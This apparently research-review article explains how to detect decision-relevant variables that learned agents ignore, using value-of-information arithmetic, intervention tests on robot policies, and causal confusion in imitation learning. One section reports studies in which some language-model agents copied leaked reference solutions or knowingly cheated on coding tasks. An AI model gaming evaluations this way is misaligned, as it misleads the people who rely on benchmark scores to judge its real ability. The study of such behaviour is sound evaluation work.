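# Detecting decision-relevant variables missing from a learned agent's internal representation

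## What it means for a policy to miss a variable

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by a rule learned from data rather than one written by a person. Examples include driving software, robot controllers, game-playing programs and assistants built on language models. Such an agent can perform well in training and everyday use even when a fact that should change its decisions has no effect on them, such as a pedestrian in the road, a word in an instruction, or the status of a group of stones in Go. These gaps are hard to find because good average performance hides them and a trained network doesn't come with a list of the variables it uses. Looking for them first requires an exact definition of a missing variable.

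### The parts of a learned agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, uses it to update an internal state, and passes that state to its policy, the function that picks the action. A reward is a number that scores what happened. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

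In current systems the policy is a neural network, which turns the observation into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the action from them. The activations it acts on are its representation of the situation. Here "policy" means the whole function from everything the agent has observed to what it does, so information can be lost inside the policy as well as before it. Some loss is normal. Murphy describes encoders that compress a large observation into a short list of numbers, which can help the agent concentrate on the relevant parts. Loss becomes a problem when the discarded information mattered to the decision.

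### Relevance as value of information

A variable matters to a decision if knowing it would let the agent do better. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, a concept that van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, trace to work by Howard in 1966. Write R for the representation, V for the variable, a for the action and G for the return. The value of V to an agent that already has R is

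$$\mathrm{VoI}(V)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G\mid a,R,V]\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G\mid a,R]\Big]$$

The first term is the average return of a decision-maker who learns both R and V and then takes the best action for each combination. The second is the same thing for a decision-maker who learns only R. If the difference is above zero, V is decision-relevant. It cannot be negative, since anyone who learns V is free to act as if they had not, and it is zero exactly when, for each R, a single action is best whatever V turns out to be. (With a sequence of decisions, the comparison is between the best whole policy that can see V and the best one that cannot.)

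An invented driving example shows the arithmetic. A pedestrian is in the road in 10% of camera frames. The costs, which are returns with the sign reversed, are these:

| | Pedestrian (10% of frames) | Clear road (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the representation contains nothing about pedestrians. Always driving on gives an average loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per frame, and always braking gives a loss of 1, so the best available rule is always to brake. An agent whose representation includes whether a pedestrian is present brakes in only one frame out of ten, for an average loss of 0.1. The information therefore reduces the average loss by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per frame.

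The blind policy in this example never hits anybody, but it brakes needlessly on clear road, which an observer could easily mistake for caution. Its loss of 0.9 relative to the informed policy is the smallest possible for a policy that ignores the pedestrian. A policy that drove on in every frame would also ignore the pedestrian, and its loss would be 9.9. The value of information is therefore a lower bound on the loss of any policy that ignores the variable. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison for compressed descriptions of the world. It defines value loss as the gap between the true optimal policy and the best policy that the compressed description still allows.

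The value of knowing whether a pedestrian is present depends on how common pedestrians are. Without that information, always braking is the best rule as long as pedestrians appear in more than 1% of frames. The information is worth at most 0.99, when pedestrians appear in exactly 1% of frames, and only 0.099 when they appear in 0.1%. A variable can therefore be nearly worthless on average and still be all that matters in the frames where it comes up, which is a reason to check what a gap was averaged over before accepting that it is small.

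The value of a variable also depends on what else the agent knows. In a minimal case from van Merwijk and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for matching a fair coin flip, and seeing the coin is worth 0.5. If the agent instead earns 1 for saying whether two fair coins match, seeing either coin alone is worth nothing, because the unseen coin leaves the answer at even odds. Once the agent has seen one coin, seeing the other is worth 0.5. If both variables are missing, a search that adds one candidate at a time will miss them.

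### Unobserved, unencoded and unused

Information about the pedestrian must pass from the road to the camera image, then to the representation, and then to the brake. It can be lost at any of these steps.

If the pedestrian is behind a parked van, the image is the same whether or not anyone is there, so the variable is unobserved. This problem is known as perceptual aliasing. Murphy gives the example of a picture of a door that could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Inspecting the network cannot reveal the pedestrian, because the image contains no information about them. The test needs outside information, such as a second camera's view or the behavior of a human driver who can see better and brakes where the policy does not. The repair is a better sensor, or memory if the pedestrian was visible a second ago. If neither is available, the policy needs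 a more cautious default. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) cites sepsis treatment as a case where memory matters, because the right decision depends on the course of the patient's vital signs and not only on the latest reading.

A variable is unencoded if it is present in the input but not reflected in the network's activations, as when an image shows a pedestrian but the network computes the same activations as for an empty road. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, state that a representation may merge two situations only if the optimal policy acts identically in both. A network that leaves out a decision-relevant variable violates this condition, and they give the example of a car whose representation lacks the colour of the stoplight. They also prove that some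 popular methods of training representations do not guarantee the condition. One such method trains activations to predict later activations without using the agent's action. In a four-state example, a representation that was optimal by this standard merged two states that required different actions, and the resulting policy earned 0.5 when 1.0 was attainable. The natural test for an unencoded variable is a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from the activations. If the probe fails even though the pedestrian is clearly visible in the image, the part of the network that builds the representation needs retraining, and a new camera would not help.

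The variable is unused if the activations do differ but the brake command does not. A probe would now succeed, and editing the activations while watching the action would reveal the fault. The repair has to be made further down the network. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) open *Encoded but Unused* with a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) that calls a red traffic light green. The answer alone does not reveal whether the redness was lost or was present and had no effect. On questions about the colour, material and shape of objects, they estimate that unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of another's. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected 25.2% of the errors where a probe had found the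 evidence, and 12% of the errors where it had not.

From outside, the three faults can look identical: the car brakes in every frame and loses 0.9. The difference is in where the loss arises. Let J(X) be the best expected return for a decision-maker who knows X, let O be everything the agent has observed, and let J(π) be what the policy actually earns. Then

$$J(O,V)-J(\pi)=\big(J(O,V)-J(O)\big)+\big(J(O)-J(R)\big)+\big(J(R)-J(\pi)\big)$$

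The three brackets give the losses from not observing V, not encoding it and not using it. In each version of the example, one bracket equals 0.9 and the other two are zero. Real systems will have some loss in all three, and the last two brackets also include losses unrelated to V.

The value-of-information formula gives zero for an unused variable V, one that the representation R contains but the policy does not use, because observing V would add nothing to R. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a companion concept, materiality, for this situation. An observation is material if removing it would lower the best attainable return. The relevance of a variable already in R is therefore the loss in best attainable return from deleting it.

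### When a policy is right to ignore a variable

Many variables have no value to a decision, and a policy can ignore them and still be optimal. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, high school affects the quality of a student's education and through it the grade, while gender affects neither, so an optimal predictor uses the school and does not need gender. A variable can also change the return and still be irrelevant to the decision. Rain that adds the same delay to every journey lowers the car's return, but the car should still brake for a pedestrian and keep going on a clear road.

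A policy can also safely ignore a variable that is redundant. If two cameras both show the pedestrian, each is worth nothing given the other, and the two together are worth 0.9. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls a variable superfluous if it belongs to no minimal representation, meaning one that is sufficient for the task but would not be if any variable were removed. Neither camera is superfluous by that definition, since a minimal representation could include either one, but a policy that uses one camera loses nothing by ignoring the other. Keeping redundant variables is not a fault either. When Xu and colleagues gave networks only the provably minimal set of variables, learning often failed to improve, and it went better when the networks also had surplus history to choose from.

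Robotics offers a less artificial example. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *LangForce* (2026) reports that one trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for the version with instructions, because the scene nearly always revealed the task. The instruction therefore added only about three percentage points on those tasks, at least for networks trained in this way. A policy that ignored it would perform almost as well as one that used it, and by the test of value it would be almost right. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares parts of LIBERO, a robot benchmark, that differ in whether the scene predicts the task. The policy under study ignored the instruction where the layout of objects predicted the task, but followed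 it in a part where a single scene supports ten goals and the instruction is the only cue.

To show that a policy's insensitivity to a variable is a fault, an evaluator has to show that the variable would have changed the best action in situations the policy will actually encounter, given the other information available to it.

### Proxies and interventions

Those situations can change, and a variable that was redundant may then become necessary. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the relevant variable in the training data and can stand in for it as long as the correlation holds. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a small example. An agent in a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6 must fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts at location 2, close to the key, so on its usual route it always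 has the key by the time it reaches location 3 or beyond. At those locations, the policy can ignore the key variable without performing worse, because location already indicates that the agent has the key. When the same agent starts at location 6 without the key, it walks up to the door and tries to open it.

The pedestrian example shows how much such a break can increase a policy's average loss. Suppose that in training every pedestrian is on a marked crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it. A policy that brakes at crossings then has an average loss of 0.1, the same as the informed policy, so knowing about the pedestrian has no value once the crossing is known. Now suppose the policy is moved to a town where crossings still appear in 10% of frames but half of the pedestrians cross elsewhere. Braking at crossings still contributes 0.1, and the missed pedestrians add 0.05 × 100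 = 5. The total of 5.1 is far worse than the loss of 1 from braking everywhere, which requires no information. The value of knowing about the pedestrian, given the crossing, has risen from zero to 0.9, although the network has not changed.

A variable and its perfect proxy always vary together in recorded data, so telling which one a policy responds to requires an intervention. An intervention, usually written do(V = v), sets a variable V to a chosen value v, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the consequences follow. In Suau's corridor, a trained agent observed at location 6 has the key and will collect the reward, but an agent placed there by intervention may not have the key. For the car, the intervention is to place a pedestrian away from any crossing, or remove one from a crossing, and see whether the car brakes for the pedestrian or for the crossing markings. Everitt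 and colleagues define a policy as responding to a variable if some intervention on that variable changes the decision in some circumstances. A proxy can also be an effect of the action itself, such as the dashboard brake light in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which comes on when the driver brakes.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to examine a policy is to replay recorded observations and compare its actions with the recorded ones. This is an open-loop test, because the next observation comes from the recording whatever the policy does. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it observes next. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both tests on robot policies in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*. For the open-loop test, they measured the error between predicted and recorded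 movements on held-out video. For the closed-loop test, they counted how often a physical two-armed robot completed its task.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures for two driving networks of identical design, one with access to the car's past positions and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity, or prediction error, of 0.834 against 0.989) but drove much worse, with a distance score of 144.92 against 268.95. An open-loop test keeps the policy on the expert's route, where the proxies are still reliable. In a closed-loop test, small errors can take the policy off that route, but they do not always do so. Suau's agent would pass a closed-loop test that began at location 2 as usual, and only changing the starting point exposes the problem. A closed-loop failure also does not show which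 variable caused it, so finding the cause usually requires an intervention as well.

### Where the gaps come from

A policy usually misses a variable for one of four reasons. First, sensors are noisy and cover only part of the scene, so some variables go unobserved. Second, an encoder with limited capacity has to drop some of the information in an image, and what it drops depends on a training objective that may have little to do with the decision. Third, the network can't learn to use a variable that never varies in the training data. A car trained only on motorways without pedestrians would learn never to brake for one, the rule that carries a penalty of 10 in town. *APT* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in vision-language-action models. Each recorded movement has an image and an action at every step but only one instruction for the whole movement, so the network learns to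 predict the movement from the images alone. Fourth, the network may learn a proxy that is easier to extract from the image than the variable itself. Tong and colleagues give the example of a background texture that always accompanies the object a robot has to pick up. Training can settle on the texture if it is easier to extract than the object's shape and position, even though these are the better guide to the right movement.

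## Changing a variable in the input and watching the action

An evaluator can test whether a robot uses an object's shape or the background to guide its reach by changing only the background and watching the arm. This test requires running the policy but not access to the network's activations, so it is usually the first one to try.

### The steps of the test

The evaluator first chooses a variable, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road, and makes pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in that variable. The street, the light and the car's speed stay the same. This is easy in a simulator but harder with photographs, where a careless edit by hand or by a generative model can also remove a shadow or leave a smudge.

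The evaluator then runs the policy on both inputs and measures how far its action distribution moves. When there are only a few possible actions, a convenient measure is the total variation distance:

$$\Delta_\pi(x,x')=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x')\big|$$

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a on input x. The distance is 0 if the policy acts identically on both inputs and 1 if it never takes the same action on both. For a robot arm, the distance between the two predicted movements serves the same purpose.

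The last step is to compare how far the policy's action moves with how far the best action moves. In the driving example, the best action changes from driving on to braking, a distance of 1. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.3 on a clear road and 0.5 when a pedestrian is present. Its action moves by 0.2, so it does respond to the pedestrian, but its expected cost in a frame with a pedestrian is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, compared with 1 for braking. If the edit changes only the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the best action doesn't change, so the policy's shouldn't either. Such harmless edits are a good control because some networks react a little to any change of pixels, and the reaction to the pedestrian counts as evidence only if it is well above that level.

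If the action changes between a pair of inputs that really differ only in the variable, the variable affects the policy in that situation. If the best action changes but the policy's action doesn't, the policy fails to adjust to the variable there. The test can't show whether information about the pedestrian was lost before it reached the network's representation, or was represented but not used. It also covers only the situations in the pairs, and the policy may behave differently on another street.

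A small difference in a robot's first movement may or may not change which object it picks up. Robotics studies therefore often run the test in closed loop and record which task the robot completes.

### Deletion, shuffling and replacement

There are several ways to change a variable, and they measure different things. Deleting it, for instance by blanking the instruction or painting out the pedestrian, shows how much worse this particular network performs without it.

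Shuffling keeps realistic values but attaches them to the wrong cases. This is permutation importance, which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trace to work by Breiman in 2001. For the j-th variable and N examples it is

$$\hat\nu_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N L\big(y_n,f(x_n^{(j)})\big)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N L\big(y_n,f(x_n)\big)$$

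where f is the trained network, y is the right answer, L is the loss, and x with the superscript (j) is the input after its j-th value has been swapped for one from a random other example.

For the car that brakes at crossings, the formula gives the crossing an importance of 9 and the pedestrian an importance of 0. In the car's training data, every pedestrian is on a crossing, every crossing has a pedestrian, and the average loss is 0.1. If an evaluator shuffles the crossing markings between frames, the car brakes in a random 10% of frames and fails to brake for 90% of the pedestrians, which raises the loss to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9.1. If the evaluator instead shuffles the pedestrians in the image but still calculates the loss from the original frames, the car's actions and its loss stay the same.

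In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied deletion and shuffling to a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The policy acts in a simulated model built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 patient states, each described by 47 features. Its survival probability of 0.8751 is the highest any policy can reach in that model. When Gross deleted the features one at a time, the fluid dose from the previous four hours had by far the largest effect on survival. Shuffling ranked the same feature first in 93.4% of states.

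Gross worries that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs, and so fail on patients unlike those in the model. The worry is reasonable because the last dose reflects earlier treatment decisions, much like the brake light in the driving study by de Haan and colleagues. But the policy is optimal in the simulated model, so nothing it ignores hurts its performance there. To find out whether it has a gap, someone would have to give it a patient whose last dose and present condition call for different treatments.

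A replacement test gives the variable a new value that calls for a different action from the rest of the input. Replacement is more informative than deletion because the new value has a right answer, so the evaluator can see whether the policy follows the variable, follows a proxy for it, or does neither. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on two tasks filmed from different camera positions, so that the viewpoint revealed the task, and then swapped the viewpoints. With the largest difference in viewpoint, the vision-language-action models pi-0 and pi-0.5 attempted the task that matched the camera in 99% and 100% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same data, never did, so the training data alone did not determine which variable a policy would ignore. SmolVLA still completed the instructed task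 in only 10% of the swapped trials, compared with 62% from the familiar viewpoints, and an evaluator who counted only successes would have rated it close to the other two.

### Robots that repeat the old task

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which replaces the instructions given to robot policies to test whether the policies follow them. They first deleted the instructions from the standard LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 97.1% of trials with the instruction and 69.1% without it. Pi-0.5 succeeded in 96.9% with it and 51.7% without it.

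For the replacement test, the researchers kept the familiar scenes and gave new instructions that the robot could physically carry out. The benchmark has 50 tasks, with 50 trials of each. Some tasks involve objects that were only part of the background in training, some use a different object from the usual one, some require a sequence of steps, and some involve objects that never appeared during fine-tuning. They counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it completed the old training task instead.

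| Policy | Success with the normal instruction | Success with no instruction | New instruction: did the instructed task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A fourth model, X-VLA, did the instructed task in 13.8% of trials and the old one in 39.3%. An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), found the same pattern. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, the models went for the original object in nearly all trials.

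The row for pi-0 shows why deleting the instruction is not enough to tell whether a model follows it. Pi-0's success fell to 18.5% without an instruction, but when given a new instruction, it did the old task more than four times as often as the requested one. Its success may have fallen because it handles empty instructions badly, whether or not it normally follows what instructions say.

A low score on the instructed task could also mean that the robot lacks the skill, particularly with objects it has never handled. To check this, Fang and colleagues repeated the 15 tasks that involve former background objects, with the same instructions, but removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up. Average success across the three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and for pi-0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots could therefore do many of these tasks, and the familiar object had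 been diverting them. Some of the remaining failures probably reflect a lack of skill, so the 13.2% overstates how far pi-0.5 disregards its instructions. The 60.9% is better evidence, because a robot that completes the old task from start to finish is not just attempting the new one badly.

The instruction did have some effect on pi-0.5. Fang and colleagues computed its action with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference by half:

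$$a=a_{\text{without}}+1.5\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

With this change, pi-0.5 touched the right object in 40.5% of trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the task in 16.8%, up from 13.2%. The same change with a factor of 3 raised OpenVLA-OFT only from 0.4% to 0.9%. So pi-0.5 gave the instruction too little weight in these scenes, and OpenVLA-OFT gave it almost none.

In tests on a physical arm, the robot followed instructions that named a drink more reliably than instructions that gave a position. The researchers fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, most demonstrations showed the middle cup being picked up. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. In a scene with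 cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, most demonstrations used the Coke, but the robot reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials when told to take the Sprite or the Fanta.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* shows, by swapping instructions, that whether the scene gives away the task matters as much as the wording. OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of trials in the scene with ten goals, but in only 0 to 1% in scenes where the layout of objects identifies the task. In those scenes, pi-0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. OpenVLA-OFT therefore ignores language in scenes where language added no information during training, but not in every scene.

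### When the benchmark does not need the variable

Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from policies that had been trained with them, whereas *LangForce* tested networks that had never been given instructions. These networks had a 44.6% success rate on the tabletop tasks, against 47.8% with instructions, which shows that the benchmark hardly requires the instruction. The comparison cannot show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them, because a network that follows its instructions fully could also score 47.8%.

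The same experiment on LIBERO shows where the instruction has value:

| Part of LIBERO | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal part, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time.

*LangForce* goes further and argues that ordinary training leads policies to ignore language. The argument concerns how much the action reveals about the instruction once the scene is known, a quantity called conditional mutual information. Write H(W | S) for the uncertainty about the instruction W that remains for someone who has seen the scene S, and H(W | S, A) for what remains once they have seen the action A as well. The mutual information is the difference between the two, and it cannot exceed the first:

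$$0\le H(W\mid S)-H(W\mid S,A)\le H(W\mid S)$$

If every scene comes with only one instruction, H(W | S) is zero and so is the mutual information. A network trained on such data gains nothing by using the words.

The inequality is correct, but it describes the data, which include no instructions that contradict the scene. It therefore doesn't determine how a trained network will respond to one. A network that has some language ability before training on these data may keep it. In the scenes where layout identifies the task, the instruction has almost no value for any policy. Yet pi-0.5 still followed a contradictory instruction in 28% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in almost none, a difference that only the replacement test could have revealed.

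*LangForce* also describes a network trained without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings. Its training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the network trained with instructions, so the movements could be predicted fairly well from the images alone. Its success rate was close to zero in a simulator whose scenes looked different from the recordings.

### Impossible inputs, stand-ins and averages

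A common objection to all these tests is that the edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that a shuffled dataset can contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A network's output on such cases is a guess, so a large change in it is weak evidence of how the network treats real people. In the driving example, shuffling produces crossings without pedestrians, which never occurred in training.

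The usual remedy is to predict the variable from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained, to keep each new value consistent with the others. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce impossible points. To avoid such points, they convert each variable to a bell-curve scale before shuffling and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the shuffled data follow the same distribution as the original if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the variables.

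An empty or garbled instruction poses the same problem as the retired child. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy made nearly the same movement when its instruction was a string such as "xxx", and concludes that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions. The result isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the scene with ten goals, OpenVLA-OFT also falls back on one default task, such as turning on the stove, when given gibberish, but it follows readable instructions there 97% of the time.

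The choice of edit can change the result in other ways. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered LIBERO instructions in five ways and traced the effects inside two models, pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted most to changed directions and strongly to empty instructions, but comparatively little to rephrasing or to the names of absent objects. A good policy should be insensitive to rephrasing. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced success for all four policies tested, while replacing only a noun generally reduced it less. The safest edit is a normal instruction for another task that is possible in the same scene, because it is a familiar kind of input and has a correct response.

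Another objection is that a correlated feature may stand in for the one under test. If a policy uses two cameras that both show the pedestrian, deleting either one may change nothing, so the evaluator has to delete both. Restricted shuffling makes this problem worse. In the driving example, a crossing always comes with a pedestrian, so shuffling the crossing only among frames that agree about the pedestrian changes no frames. The crossing's measured importance falls from 9 to 0, even though the car brakes only for crossings.

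*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains why. Restricted shuffling estimates how much worse the network would predict if it were retrained without the variable, which is the comparison *LangForce* makes. This measures what the variable adds to the others. Unrestricted shuffling measures whether this particular network depends on the variable, but it creates unrealistic inputs. *TRIP* (2025), which offers a statistical test for the distortion these inputs cause, compares the two scores on simulated data. Two correlated features scored much higher with unrestricted shuffling. *TRIP* interprets the difference as inflation, though some of it may come from the restricted score being too low. Neither score is wrong, but someone looking for a policy's blind spots needs to know whether a score measures what the variable adds or whether the network depends on it.

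An evaluator also cannot assume that a policy has learned a stand-in just because one was available. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a robot policy fine-tuned on images with a coloured square painted in one corner, where the colour identified the task in every frame. When the instruction and the square disagreed, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the squares. This is probably because the pretrained network could already read instructions and did not need the square. In the experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, the policy did come to rely mainly on the camera viewpoint. The square and the viewpoint both predicted the task perfectly in training, and only tests with conflicting values showed which one a policy relied on.

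An average can hide large differences between situations. OpenVLA-OFT's 69.1% success without instructions averages over parts of LIBERO as different as Object, where it succeeds 98.2% of the time, and Goal, where it succeeds 10.0% of the time. An average can also hide rare cases completely, like the pedestrian who appears in only 0.1% of frames. The remedy is to report results separately for each kind of situation, as Gross does by ranking the features in every state, and to concentrate the test pairs where the best action changes. This requires knowing which situations those are, so a rare case that nobody thought to include will still be missed.

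### Agents that find the answer and do not use it

The same test works on language-model agents, which carry out computer tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, GLM-4.7, and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

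On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. The file's name appeared on the agent's screen in 79 to 81% of runs, but the agent opened or ran the file in only 37 to 50%. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, calendars and similar apps, the solution was a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw this description in more than 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%. gpt-oss-120b saw it in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

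The solution would have changed the best action, at least if the goal is to pass the benchmark. With the file present, gpt-oss-120b solved 55.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and 81.7% when the researchers told it to look for the file and run it. The information was on the screen, so the agents had observed it, but the experiment doesn't show whether their networks failed to encode the file's importance or encoded it and didn't use it.

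Another possible explanation is that the agents recognised a leaked answer and declined to use it. If the task is to solve the problem independently, copying earns nothing, so the planted file is irrelevant to the decision and an agent that ignores it isn't missing a decision-relevant variable. Some models do decline to use leaked answers. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), gpt-5.6-sol, warned that its environment might contain a vulnerability, wrote that it would avoid leaked labels, while gemini-3.1-pro copied a reference solution. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks on which they could cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. Other models did, and their reasoning nearly always showed that they knew they were cheating.

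For the agents in the planted-solution study, the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after coming across a solution they did not use. The agents never described the solution as a possible trap. They said they preferred their own approach in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Usually they either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing. This is not conclusive by itself, because an agent can have a reason that it doesn't write down.

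Other results from the study don't depend on what the agents wrote. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt already included an instruction to investigate every file they found. Giving gpt-oss-120b a larger reasoning budget raised its use of the file from 11% to 37%. More reasoning should, if anything, have lowered that rate if the model had been avoiding the file because using it seemed wrong. The researchers also renamed the file README.md, which gives no hint of a leaked answer, and the rate hardly changed (37.5% against 37.1%). If the agents had been avoiding the file because it looked like cheating, the plain name should have raised the rate.

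Open models don't seem strongly reluctant to use existing answers by default, either. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave three newer open models software bugs whose real fixes were available online. With network access and ordinary instructions, the agents tried to obtain or reconstruct the existing fix in 61 to 90% of runs. When the prompt told them to work independently, this fell to between 10 and 14%. These agents searched for answers, whereas those in the planted-solution study came across one they weren't looking for. This difference fits the suggestion by Engländer and colleagues that training teaches agents to act on the information they seek and not to notice the rest.

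The drop in the study by Ludwig and colleagues also shows that one added instruction can stop an agent from using helpful information. A planted answer is therefore a poor test of what models notice if they refuse to cheat. A better test uses helpful information that no rule forbids, such as a note in the documentation that a command's syntax has changed.

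## How imitation learning replaces causes with proxies

Many of the robots that ignored a new instruction and did the scene's usual task had learned by imitating demonstrations. Imitation is prone to this kind of mistake because an expert's earlier actions leave traces in the next observation. These traces can predict the expert's next action better than the learner's estimate of what actually causes that action.

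### Behavioural cloning and the brake light

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An engineer records what an expert observes and does, then trains a network to predict the action from the observation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x),a)\big]$$

Here x is an observation, a is the expert's action, θ is the set of the network's adjustable parameters, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the expert's action and the policy's. The method needs no reward and no trial and error, and most large robot policies now learn this way. But the average covers only situations the expert encountered, and the policy can reach others.

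De Haan and colleagues illustrate the danger with two driving networks of the same design. The first receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the second receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on.

Testing on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the light follows the brake in those recordings too. A network that reads the light predicts the expert's braking there just as well. Low held-out error shows that the network can predict the expert from the image, but not what in the image it relies on.

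### The causal graph behind the failure

The light and the driver's next action go together because they share a cause. With arrows from causes to effects, and t for the current frame, the relevant part of the graph is

$$\text{light}_t\leftarrow(\text{pedestrian}_{t-1},\text{brake}_{t-1})\rightarrow\text{pedestrian}_t\rightarrow\text{brake}_t$$

If there was a pedestrian a moment ago, the driver was braking, so the brake light is on. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver will keep braking. The light is therefore correlated with further braking but does not cause it.

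The earlier driving example shows why training would prefer the light. Pedestrians are in 10% of frames, and the expert brakes exactly when one is present. Suppose each pedestrian stays for ten frames on average, so one arrives in 1% of frames and one leaves in another 1%. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The network's own reading of whether a pedestrian is present is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the expert brakes:

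| Network's reading | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 97% | 4% |
| Clear road | 69% | 0.3% |

The more likely action matches the light in every case. A policy that follows the light chooses a different action from the expert in only 2% of held-out frames, compared with 20% for a policy that relies on its reading of the road. Any comparison on recorded data therefore favours following the light.

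On the road, the light shows what the policy itself did a moment ago. If the car starts with the light on, the policy brakes forever. If the car starts with the light off, the policy never brakes, and its average loss is 10 per frame. The policy that relies on its unreliable reading has an average loss of only 2.26, although it made ten times as many errors on the recordings.

The table gives p(A | X), the probability of an action given what the learner observes. Driving safely requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of an action when something other than the expert has set the light. If someone switched the light off by hand, the light would carry no information about pedestrians, and the chance that the expert brakes given a reading of "pedestrian" would be 31%, not 4%. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner needs the correct causal graph to get these interventional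 probabilities right.

In the example, the network relies more on the light than on the pedestrian only because the pedestrian is hard to see. If its reading of the pedestrian were perfect, the light would add nothing. With the light off, braking becomes the likelier action only when that reading is right in about 99% of frames.

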